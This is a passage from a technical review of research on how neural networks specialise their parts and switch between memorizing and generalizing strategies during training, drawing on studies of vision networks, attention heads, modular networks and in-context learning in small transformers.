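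Their success shows that a power law in the loss is not evidence for discrete skills, though such skills may still exist. A theory of the average loss can't predict whether a network learns addition before French, or explain why the order changes when the training mixture changes. On those questions, skill-based theories have made correct predictions in small experiments. Both accounts could be true if learning to use a longer context means acquiring many particular skills. Later work has also found sudden improvements masked by the average loss of real language models, which fits the skill-based account better than a purely smooth one.

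On balance, skills are real units in the artificial tasks that researchers built out of them, but they remain a convenient description for language models. Michaud and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Minniti and colleagues also note that nobody has checked whether their method recovers the same units from different runs.

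Researchers use this model as a convenient description. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to argue that the benefit of a larger language model depends on how much unique text is available, since repeating the same text adds no new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should reach a lower loss with the same resources. Both arguments require only that a language model's loss depends on how many skills it has learned, so they would still hold if it learned each skill gradually.

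## Experiments on how parts of a network take on different jobs

Theories of skill learning predict when a network will acquire a skill, but mostly not which of its parts will perform it. The neurons in a layer at first differ only in their random weights. After training, however, some neurons in a vision network respond to colour and others to black-and-white edges, and disabling one group of neurons can ruin performance on one task without affecting another.

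### How identical parts come to differ

If two neurons in one layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same value and have the same effect on the loss. They therefore receive the same gradient and stay identical after every update. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) derives a similar result for attention heads in a simplified transformer layer. The heads can become different only because their random starting weights differ or because the batches of data vary at random.

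A linear network with two hidden neurons shows what happens to a small difference. Neuron $i$ multiplies its input by an incoming weight $w_i$ and an outgoing weight $h_i$, so it contributes $h_i w_i$ to the output. The two contributions have to add up to a target $s$. Under gradient descent with small steps,

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = h_i\,(s - h_1w_1 - h_2w_2), \qquad \frac{dh_i}{dt} = w_i\,(s - h_1w_1 - h_2w_2)$$

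As in Nam and colleagues' two-layer model, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights scale each other's gradients, so the more a neuron contributes, the faster its contribution grows. But if the two weights start out equal in each neuron, both neurons' contributions grow at the same percentage rate, and a neuron that starts twice as strong as the other ends twice as strong. In this simple case, the initial difference does not turn into a division of labour. For that to happen, one neuron has to learn a particular job faster than the other, or there has to be more than one job.

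### Branches in vision networks

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied vision networks in which some layers divide into branches, groups of neurons that cannot exchange information until the branches rejoin. The earliest example they know of is AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Its designers split the first two layers in two so they could train the network on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch developed mainly detectors for black-and-white edges and stripes, and the other developed mainly detectors for broad patches of colour.

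Voss and colleagues propose a feedback loop as the explanation. If the first layer of one branch happens to have slightly more colour detectors, the second layer can build colour features more easily than edge features. Once it has built some, the gradient favours first-layer neurons that supply more colour information. In the other branch, the same process favours edges. They offer this as an intuition and have not tested it.

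There is better evidence that the grouping is real in InceptionV1, another image classifier, which has layers with four branches each. In one of these layers, all nine detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour were in a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons. If each detector were equally likely to be anywhere in the layer, the probability of this would be less than one in 100 million. In a neighbouring layer, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons, and the same calculation gives a probability below one in $10^{20}$. Both calculations assume that nobody chose the feature categories with the branches in mind.

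Both branches also examine larger patches of the image than their neighbours do, which may suit some features better than others, but patch size alone can't explain how the two branches differ. The two layers contain fairly similar features, yet the branch that collected colour detectors in one layer has no curve detectors, and its counterpart in the other layer has no colour detectors.

The split between colour and black-and-white recurs when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other architectures, or use a different collection of photographs. Signs of it appear even in networks whose early layers have no branches. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between the first two layers of such a network and found that the main pattern separated colour from black-and-white, while the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more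 than two branches would also divide by level of detail. They built one with four branches, and it did. One branch handled fine black-and-white detail, two handled medium detail (one mostly black-and-white, one colour), and one handled coarse colour. This is only one small network, but the theory had not been fitted to it. The images and the task determine that colour is one of the jobs, and chance presumably determines which branch gets it.

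### A race that favours sharing

The feedback loop explains why related features gather in one place, but not whether two tasks will use the same features. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked this out mathematically for a class of networks called gated deep linear networks. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs, but gates switch groups of neurons and connections on or off for each example. Because different examples take different routes, the network can solve problems that no ordinary linear network can, such as XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. On XOR, the calculated learning curve closely matched those of standard non-linear networks.

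Their main example has $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, which makes $M^2$ tasks. One task might be to write down a spoken word, and another to read a written word aloud. The network could have a separate pathway for each task, run all the tasks through one shared middle layer, or have small groups of tasks share pathways. Each arrangement can reach zero training error.

Let $P$ be the number of tasks that run through a given middle layer. $B_2$ is the strength of that layer for one component of what the network has to learn, and $B_1$ is the strength of the first and last layers, which the derivation assumes to be equal. Saxe and colleagues show that

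$$\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\,E\,B_1B_2, \qquad \frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,E\,B_1^2, \qquad E = S - D\,B_1^2B_2$$

$E$ is what the pathway still has to learn. It depends on $S$, which measures how strongly the input predicts the output in the data, and on $D$, the variance of the input. Time is in units that depend on the step size.

The factors in front of the gradients determine which pathway learns fastest. The gradient for a weight is a sum over all the tasks that use it, so a middle layer that serves $P$ tasks receives $P$ contributions. A first or last layer serves only the tasks with its own kind of input or output, so it receives $\sqrt{P}$. With ten kinds of input and ten of output, moving from a separate pathway for each task to one shared by all 100 raises the factor from 1/100 to 1 for the middle layer, and from 1/100 to 1/10 for the outer layers.

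Shared and separate pathways in the same network learn from the same error. The most widely shared pathway learns fastest, and once it has learned the mapping, hardly any error remains to drive learning in the others. The number of tasks that use a pathway therefore has much the same effect here as the frequency of a skill in the quantization model.

The result of the race affects how the network handles combinations of input and output that were missing from its training. Saxe and colleagues trained each kind of input with only some kinds of output. When training covered few combinations, sharing had little speed advantage, and the networks failed on the others. When it covered about 40% or more, the shared pathway won reliably and the networks also succeeded on untrained combinations. The threshold was similar for 1,600 tasks made by transforming small photographs and for 10,000 tasks based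 on handwritten digits.

The size of the starting weights also mattered. In the theoretical example, networks with small and large starting weights all reached zero training error, but only those with small ones developed shared representations and handled untrained combinations. When the starting weights are large, the network's initial random features are already rich enough to solve the training tasks, so training barely changes them. This difference shows up in the loss curve but not in the final training loss. The loss falls in stages when the starting weights are small and in one quick, smooth curve when they are large.

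This example favors sharing because every task requires the same mapping from input to output, so using one pathway for several tasks doesn't hurt performance on any of them. The researchers also set the gates themselves, whereas an ordinary network has to learn which neurons to use for each input.

### What the starting weights decide

In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of a race to a single task, again using the linear network with two hidden neurons. They asked under what conditions one neuron finishes learning before the other has properly begun. When this happens, the network specialises in a narrow sense, with one neuron performing the whole task and the other contributing nothing.

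The answer depends on the imbalance between a neuron's outgoing and incoming weights, $\lambda = h^2 - w^2$, which stays constant during training. It follows from the earlier equations that a neuron's contribution $\omega = hw$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\omega_i}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda_i^2 + 4\omega_i^2}\;(s - \omega_1 - \omega_2)$$

A neuron with a tiny contribution barely changes at first if $\lambda$ is zero, but starts learning at once if $\lambda$ is large. Suppose two neurons have a combined target of 1 and each starts with a contribution of 0.01. The balanced neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 0.1, while the unbalanced one has an incoming weight of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 1. By the end of training, the balanced neuron contributes about 0.04 and the unbalanced one about 0.96.

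Jarvis and colleagues tested this in a larger network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of simple 3D scenes. They made the starting weights smaller in the early layers of the compressing part and larger in its last layer, or the reverse. Smaller early weights led the network to represent separate properties of the scene in more clearly separate units, with almost no change in reconstruction quality. They describe this as preliminary evidence.

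When a network with two hidden neurons learned to imitate a network with one, starting the two neurons with unequal outgoing weights had the strongest influence on whether the network specialised, although the overall size of the weights also had an effect. Jarvis and colleagues call this unequal start high "weight entropy". The term is confusing because they also use entropy to score finished networks, where a high value means the neurons share the work evenly.

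Earlier researchers had concluded that networks specialise if their neurons use an S-shaped activation function (the non-linear function that each neuron applies), but not if they use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that made a ReLU network specialise and kept a network with an S-shaped activation function from specialising.

How a network divides work among its neurons can affect how it learns a second task, even when it makes no difference to performance on the first. One method for preventing forgetting penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task. If one neuron does the work and the other is idle, this protects the working neuron and leaves the idle one free to learn. If both neurons do the same work, the method penalises changes to both equally. In that case, the network forgot the first task when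 the penalty was weak and failed to learn the second when it was strong.

### Attention heads that separate in stages

Unlike the two-neuron network, which has only one job, the model that Sagitova and colleagues studied has several for its parts to take on, and small differences between those parts do grow. They trained a single attention layer on sequences in which one token carries a signal and the rest are noise. The layer has to pick out the signal token. Each head gives more weight to tokens that point in a particular direction, and the layer averages the heads' outputs.

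In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips from one sequence to the next. At first, all the heads move together towards the constant part. Later, some turn towards the positive version of the flipping part and others towards the negative one, because this covers both cases better than having all the heads point the same way. With tokens of 10,000 dimensions, the first stage took about one unit of training time, and the heads began to separate after about ten units. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, because in more dimensions the heads start with smaller differences along the relevant directions, and these take longer to become noticeable.

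If the signal has several variable parts, the heads separate along them one after another, starting with the most variable. The heads may split unevenly at first, but in some simulations, those that first joined the wrong group later switched, and the groups ended up equal. The random starting weights therefore affect which head goes where, but training can correct some unhelpful arrangements.

An attention head's job need not correspond to one feature. Standard attention uses softmax, a function that turns a head's scores into positive weights that add up to one. With three variable features and eight heads, the heads learned combinations of all three features instead of specialising in one each. When Sagitova and colleagues instead normalised the weights across all heads together, the heads tended to learn single features. Similarly, when the signal was a handwritten digit, heads with standard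 softmax each mixed several digits, while the alternative produced heads with clearly distinct ones. Anyone who inspects a network for a "colour head" or a "number head" may therefore miss that the heads divide the work in a less intuitive way.

Surplus heads also add noise in this model, because softmax weights must add up to one and so a head contributes to the average even when no token suits it. This problem may not carry over to full transformers, which have further weights that can partly cancel the output of unhelpful heads. In a different solvable model of attention, surplus heads do almost no harm.

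### Networks trained on many tasks at once

Neuroscientists trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, on 20 cognitive tasks at once to study whether the tasks would share neurons or use separate ones. Most were tasks that laboratories use with animals, such as remembering a stimulus, comparing two stimuli or responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus. An extra input indicated which task to perform. For each of the 256 recurrent neurons in their main network, the researchers measured how much its activity varied between the stimuli of each task.

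The neurons formed about 15 clusters, each active in a particular set of tasks. The researchers then disabled the clusters one at a time. One was important mainly for the tasks that required an opposite response. Two others supported decisions, each for one of the two types of stimulus. Another served both working memory and perceptual decisions. The clusters corresponded more to processes shared by several tasks than to whole tasks, so tasks with a step in common used the same neurons for it. The pattern recurred in networks that the researchers trained independently with the same settings.

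The researchers also trained 256 networks with different settings. Among those that reached at least 90% on every task, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest numbers the clustering method allowed. The activation function had the largest effect, for reasons the researchers could not explain. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with functions that level off at high values had only two.

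This seems to contradict Jarvis and colleagues, who found the starting weights more important than the activation function, but the two findings could both hold in their own settings. The 20-task experiment compared only two schemes for starting weights and did not vary the balance between layers. It also measured a different kind of specialisation, in which groups of neurons serve different tasks, rather than one neuron making another unnecessary. The order of training also mattered, as the networks' internal organisation was markedly different when they learned the tasks one after another with a method that limits forgetting.

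Some vision networks show a stronger separation. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognise faces and objects, which the human brain processes with partly separate systems. A network could do well at both tasks by using the same features for both or by dividing itself internally. In a talk about this work, Dobs reported that the networks separated the two tasks into distinct pathways, although nobody had built in any knowledge of either task. Networks that learned to recognise food or cars alongside objects showed less separation.

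MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that only the network's final stages had parts dedicated to faces, while the early stages did general visual processing. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, concludes that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment shows that a network can reach this arrangement without an innate face system. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement is the best one, because gradient descent can favour a solution for being quick to learn, as the race between pathways shows.

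Different abilities can also emerge in a network without a clear boundary between the parts that support them. The 2025 preprint *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* compares many vision models with hours of recordings of human brain activity and behaviour. It identifies two central abilities, recognising objects and recognising motion without cues from appearance, and reports that both emerge when a model learns to understand how the world changes. The models suggest an organisation that is spread out and changes gradually across the cortex, rather than the separate "what" and "where" streams described in textbooks. This conclusion depends on treating the models as stand-ins for the brain, but a model can predict brain activity well without having learned in the same way.

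These results are easier to reconcile when we consider what the tasks require. Sharing is more useful when many tasks need the same information. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that networks trained on many tasks learn a common, abstract representation of the variables behind them, even when only a fraction of the tasks relate closely to those variables. Separation becomes more useful when the same input requires different responses in different situations. Johnston and Fusi describe such a case in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*. Faces and objects probably require different features in the late stages of processing but not in the early ones, which would explain why the network divides only towards the end. None of this work provides a formula for predicting,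 from the data alone, where a network will separate two arbitrary tasks.

### Separate modules with overlapping jobs

Engineers can try to make parts of a network do different jobs by building it out of separate modules. A network has structural modularity if its connections are much denser within modules than between them, and functional modularity if the modules do different jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested whether structural modularity guarantees functional modularity.

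In their main test, each network had two modules of 25 neurons, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. If the sum of the digits was odd, the network had to report the first digit, and otherwise the second. (It also had to give the answer under the reverse rule, to keep the task balanced.) A module needs to recognise only its own digit and to tell the other whether that digit is odd or even, which takes a single bit. Béna and Goodman varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. For these networks, a standard measure of structural modularity is

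$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The modularity measure $Q$ is 0 if all the connections between modules exist and approaches 0.5 as they disappear. Researchers regard networks with values above 0.4 as very modular, but at that level the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when $Q$ was close to its maximum. Béna and Goodman found this with three measures of specialisation. They trained a new classifier to read each digit from one module's output, disabled one module at a time, and checked whether a module's activity depended more on one digit than on the other.

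The formula makes the result less surprising. $Q$ exceeds 0.4 whenever $p$ is below one ninth, which still allows 69 connections in each direction, enough to pass on far more than one bit. With a single connection in each direction, $Q$ is 0.498.

Other conditions mattered as much as the wiring. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, since knowing one then revealed much about the other. It was stronger when the two inputs were letters from separate sets. Giving the modules separate inputs also encouraged it, as did a narrow layer at each module's output, which favours discarding irrelevant information. If both modules received both digits, they divided the work mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits alone. A large network with spare capacity may therefore be less likely to divide its work, although these networks were tiny and the task was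 simple.

Specialisation changed while a network was processing a single example. Modules with many connections between them lost much of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate. When the images were noisy, specialisation kept falling, because each new exchange gave each module more information about the other's digit. How specialised a module appears can therefore depend on when it is measured.

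AlexNet's clean division between colour and edges fits these findings, because its two branches have no connections until they rejoin. The 20-task networks, however, formed clusters even though their designers had not built in any modules. Separate modules are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a division of labour. Similarly, mixture-of-experts language models are designed with parallel sub-networks, but this design does not determine what each sub-network does.

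## Experiments on why a network changes strategy for the same task

A network can change how it does a task during training even though the task, data source and objective stay the same. Most of the evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Researchers train small transformers on sequences from many related tasks, then test them on a task not seen in training. Some networks succeed, some fail, and some succeed for part of the run and then lose the ability while their loss on the training tasks keeps falling.

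### Recalling an urn or counting balls

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, study this with a setting they call balls and urns. Each of $D$ urns holds balls of $m$ colours in its own proportions. Each urn is a task, so $D$ here is the number of tasks, not the size of a dataset. To make a training sequence, a program picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. The transformer has to predict each ball's colour from the earlier ones, without the urn's identity as input.

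There are two good ways to do this. One is to compare the draws with a stored list of the $D$ urns, work out how probable each urn is, and average their proportions accordingly. The other is to ignore the list and count colours. Wurgaft and colleagues call these the memorizing predictor $M$ and the generalizing predictor $G$. If $f_w$ is the probability that task $w$ gives to the next item $s_i$, then

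$$M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(w_d \mid s_{<i})\, f_{w_d}(s_i \mid s_{<i}), \qquad G(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \int p(w \mid s_{<i})\, f_w(s_i \mid s_{<i})\, dw$$

Both apply Bayes' rule to the items so far, $s_{<i}$, but they start from different priors. The prior in $M$ gives equal probability to each task in the training set and none to any other task. The prior in $G$ is the whole distribution from which the researchers drew those tasks. For urns with uniformly random proportions, the formulas become

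$$M(k) = \frac{\sum_d w_d^{(k)} \prod_j \big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}}{\sum_d \prod_j \big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}}, \qquad G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}$$

where $w_d^{(k)}$ is the proportion of colour $k$ in urn $d$, and $n_k$ is the number of balls of that colour among the $n$ draws so far.

Suppose training used two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%, and the rest blue. After ten draws from the first urn, eight of them red, $M$ gives a probability of 79.8% for another red ball and $G$ gives 75%. The memorizing predictor is closer to the true 80% because it allows for only two possible urns. But if the balls come from a new urn that is half red, and 50 of the first 100 are red, $G$ gives 50% while $M$ gives 30%, the proportion in the stored urn that better fits the draws.

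The memorizing predictor does not store training sequences, and it works on new sequences from the urns used in training. For this reason, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) describes the label "memorizing" as misleading and calls the strategy "specialised" instead.

### Two patterns in three settings

The second setting is linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of weights, and each sequence contains inputs paired with the noisy outputs those weights produce. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard way to estimate such weights from examples. The memorizing predictor averages the $D$ weight lists from training, counting a list more heavily the better it fits the examples so far.

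The third setting is classification, with $D$ items that each have a fixed label, 0 or 1. The input contains labeled noisy copies of some items, followed by another, unlabeled noisy copy of one of them. The generalizing predictor copies the label from similar items in the input. The memorizing predictor ignores those examples and looks up the label of the most similar stored item.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, mostly for 100,000 steps. To find out which strategy a transformer $h$ resembled, they measured the distance $d$ between its predictions and those of each predictor, and combined the distances into a relative distance:

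$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

The relative distance is 0 if the transformer matches $G$ and 1 if it matches $M$. If the predictors are 1 apart and the transformer is 0.8 from $G$ and 0.2 from $M$, the relative distance is 0.8. A transformer far from both predictors could also score 0.5, so the researchers checked the absolute distances too.

All three settings gave the same two patterns. After a fixed amount of training, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, they came close to the generalizing predictor early on and later moved to the memorizing one, which is called transient generalization. This change is hard to detect from the training loss. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the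 training loss falls steadily at every level of task diversity, but the test loss rises during training if diversity is low.

Both patterns were already known from single settings. *Contrast Matters* (2026) cites Chan and colleagues, who found in 2022 that networks learn from context when related examples recur within a training sequence, and otherwise store the answers in their weights. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues found that networks memorize when trained on fewer than a critical number of regression tasks, and generalize when trained on more. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms a sharp threshold in a solvable model and finds that it does not depend on the choice of test tasks. Also in 2023, Singh and colleagues showed that in-context learning can fade with further training. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the usual test for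 this fading, which tracks accuracy on inputs that a model can answer only from the context.

### Weighing loss against complexity

The memorizing predictor $M$ nearly always has the lower loss on the training tasks, yet a network trained to lower that loss first learns the generalizing predictor $G$. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by treating training as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use. After training, the log odds of $M$ against $G$ equal the log odds before training plus the evidence from the data.

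Because loss is a negative log probability, each sequence adds the difference in loss, $\Delta L = L_G - L_M$, to the evidence for $M$. After $N$ sequences, an ideal learner would have $N\Delta L$ of evidence. Real networks learn less from each step, and the gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$. Summing $n^{-\alpha}$ over $N$ steps gives a total roughly proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the researchers replace $N$ with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

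For the odds before training, they assume that networks are biased towards simple solutions. A predictor with complexity $K$ gets a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. In principle, $K$ is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor. Nobody can compute this length in general, so they compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four compression programs and took the smallest result. The file for $M$ contains every urn and grows with $D$, whereas the file for $G$ does not. Putting the two terms together gives

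$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^\beta, \qquad \Delta K(D)^\beta = \ln 2\,\big(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)$$

The predicted output of the transformer is a mixture that gives $M$ a weight of $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and $G$ the remaining weight. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have to be estimated from the transformer's predictions, and they differ from the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in earlier formulas. The derivation treats $\gamma$ as fixed even though it contains the predictor's loss, so the equation's form is partly a reasonable guess.

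For a small example, take $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, a loss advantage of 0.025 for memorizing and a complexity term of 5.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorizing | $\eta$ | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 40,000 | 5.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 92% |

Neither strategy's loss changes between the rows. The simpler strategy starts ahead because of the prior, and the evidence for the better-fitting one builds up until it outweighs that lead. The switch comes when $\eta = 0$, at

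$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If doubling the number of urns raised the complexity term from 5 to 7.5 and lowered the loss advantage to 0.02, the switch would take about 141,000 steps instead of 40,000, 3.5 times as long. The loss advantage shrinks because a long enough list of urns includes a close match for almost any urn, which makes the two predictors nearly equivalent. As the loss advantage approaches zero, the switching time goes to infinity.

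If the complexity term grows as $D^\beta$ and the loss advantage stays constant, this time, $N^*$, grows as $D^{\beta/(1-\alpha)}$. That is faster than linear growth with diversity only if $\beta$ is greater than $1-\alpha$, which the equation alone does not guarantee.

### Predictions on conditions outside the fit

For each version of a setting, Wurgaft and colleagues did 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks and measured each run at many points, which gave them a grid of results. They estimated the three constants from 80% of the grid and held back the other 20%. They describe the predictions as almost perfect on both the fitted and the held-back data. Over 72 grids, the average $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 in linear regression. Average agreement with the transformer was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns.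 The weight $\sigma(\eta)$ also correlated with the relative distance at 0.98 or higher in each setting, although they had not used that distance in the fit.

This is an impressive result for three constants. An earlier method estimated a separate mixing weight for each point, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of these grids, and it could not predict new points. But each grid has its own constants, and the held-out points come from the same grids as the others, so predicting them is easier than predicting a new setting. The complexity measure also failed in three versions of the classification setting when there were few items. Transformers memorized the items much more than the equation predicted, because the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five there, which fixed most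 of the problem but added what amounts to a fourth adjustable constant.

The prediction about switching time is harder to test because it needs much longer training. In the balls-and-urns task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million steps with 256 and 10 million with 512. The observed switching times grew faster than linearly and mostly followed the predicted curve, except for the last two, where the transformers moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted.

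These runs used a gradually shrinking step size. With a constant step size, the transformers often stopped partway between the two predictors instead of reaching $M$. The equation rules out stopping partway. Shrinking the step size helped in some runs, but the effect was fragile. In linear regression, it worked when the step size was first increased over 500 training steps, but failed when the increase took 5,000. The equation gets the direction and rough timing of the change right, but it leaves out something about how networks learn.

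### Shortage of data or speed of learning

Cagnetta and Christensen studied the same urn problem without fitting any constants. They asked how much data each strategy needs. A list of $D$ urns with $m$ colours contains $D(m-1)$ independent numbers. By a general statistical rule, a learner that estimates them from $N$ sequences of $T$ draws has an excess loss of about

$$\frac{D(m-1)}{2NT}$$

Memorizing thus requires many more draws than there are numbers on the list. The rule for counting colours is a linear function of the counts, with about $m^2$ numbers to estimate however many urns there are. If there are enough urns, the network can learn to count long before it has enough data to learn the list, and the gap grows in proportion to $D$.

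One-layer transformers closely followed this prediction. When their loss on the training urns was plotted against the ratio of draws to numbers on the list, it fell along nearly the same curve for different numbers of urns and colours. Their loss on new urns first fell, then rose at about the predicted point. With 64 colours and 32 urns, the transformer ended training worse on new urns than uniform guessing.

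In this theory, the data needed for the switch grows linearly with diversity, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that the number of training steps grows faster than linearly. The two results are compatible because data and training steps are different quantities. In the experiment with 512 urns and eight colours, the list contains about 4,000 numbers, and each training step supplied 64 sequences of 128 draws, or 8,192 draws in total. A hundred steps would have provided far more than the theoretical minimum, yet the researchers allowed 10 million steps. Most of the delay must therefore come from how gradient descent learns, which Cagnetta and Christensen leave to future work.

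Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested the effect of learning speed directly in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Their tasks were Markov chains, which are sequences where each state depends only on the one before it, with ten possible states. A network could use four strategies, since it could memorize or generalize, and do either using the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states. Soon after training began, the networks generalized from the frequencies of single states. They then began to memorize if there were fewer than about 94 chains, and abruptly began to generalize from pairs if there were more.

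Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race between circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out a computation. Suppose that the output mixes the predictions of two circuits:

$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ if circuit $a$ predicts better. The gradients for circuit $a$ are proportional to $\vartheta$ and those for circuit $b$ to $1-\vartheta$, so a small early lead for one circuit speeds up its learning and slows the other's. The circuit that is ahead can come to dominate even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss. This resembles the race between pathways that Saxe and colleagues analysed, but here the circuits are different solutions to the same task.

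Two interventions tested the explanation. The first slowed the learning of the pair-based generalizing circuit by shrinking the gradients for one of its components, without changing the network's computation. This roughly doubled the threshold. The second made memorizing easier by supplying the identity of the chain to a later part of the network, which raised the threshold about tenfold.

The loss and complexity account has difficulty explaining the first intervention, which changed neither the loss nor the complexity of either strategy. The prior could be extended to include learning speed, but compressed file size does not measure learning speed. Networks may often adopt simple solutions early because those solutions are quick to learn. When simplicity and learning speed do not go together, as in this experiment, speed appears to matter more.

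### Whether the switch always comes

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the diversity threshold, longer training only brings a transformer closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their linear regression experiments with 256 or 512 tasks, transformers moved closer to both the generalizing and the memorizing predictor over 100,000 steps, but approached the memorizing one faster. They expect an eventual switch to memorization, but did not see one in those runs. Cagnetta and Christensen consider this switch inevitable unless something limits the network's parameters or its training.

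Gibson and colleagues found evidence of such a limit. When trained on between 94 and several thousand chains, their networks first generalized and later began to memorize. The delay grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so it would be about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500. Above about 7,000 chains, they expect the network to generalize indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve that many. The 7,000 threshold is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network will never switch. It is consistent with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorize more.

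### Strategies that help each other

Competition explains why one strategy replaces another, but not why the losing strategy appears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that eventually wins can help the other one to form. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on pictures of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each input showed two labelled characters and then a third from one of the same two classes, which the network had to label. The network could copy the label from the input or, because each class kept the same label throughout training, recall it.

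To tell these apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in the input. Early in training, the networks gave the swapped label, so they were copying. Later they gave the label from training, but they could barely produce a label that was missing from the input. The final strategy was a hybrid that used stored knowledge to choose between the two labels in the input. It matches neither of the ideal predictors in the classification setting of Wurgaft and colleagues, where the memorizing predictor ignores the examples.

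The two strategies shared most of the second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour at each stage barely changed. The change in strategy came from the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

The researchers then trained networks on data with randomly changing labels, where only copying works. These networks learned to copy very slowly, even though copying had appeared quickly in the ordinary runs. Learning became fast when the researchers supplied a finished second layer from an ordinary run. Second layers from networks that had learned only the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Copying therefore forms more easily when the data also allow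 the hybrid strategy, because learning the hybrid builds a part that copying needs. However, copying never appears if the hybrid is already complete.

Singh and colleagues capture this in a small model with four vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\Big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

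Starred vectors are the targets, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all its parts are right. Copying uses $a$, the hybrid uses $d$, and both use $b$ and $c$. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time. The constant $\mu$ makes copying slightly worse in the long run, and $d$ is slower to learn because it has 160 entries and $a$ has 20. In simulations, $a$ nearly reaches its target and then shrinks back to zero as $d$ replaces it.

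When $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that copying would persist in real networks if it were no less accurate than the hybrid. The researchers removed copying's main disadvantage by making the third picture identical to one of the first two, instead of another drawing of the same character. Copying then persisted to the end of training. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, though that test is weaker because copying had not fully faded in the comparison run either. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation has no term for shared parts, so it could not have predicted that removing one viable strategy would slow the other.

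### From urns to text

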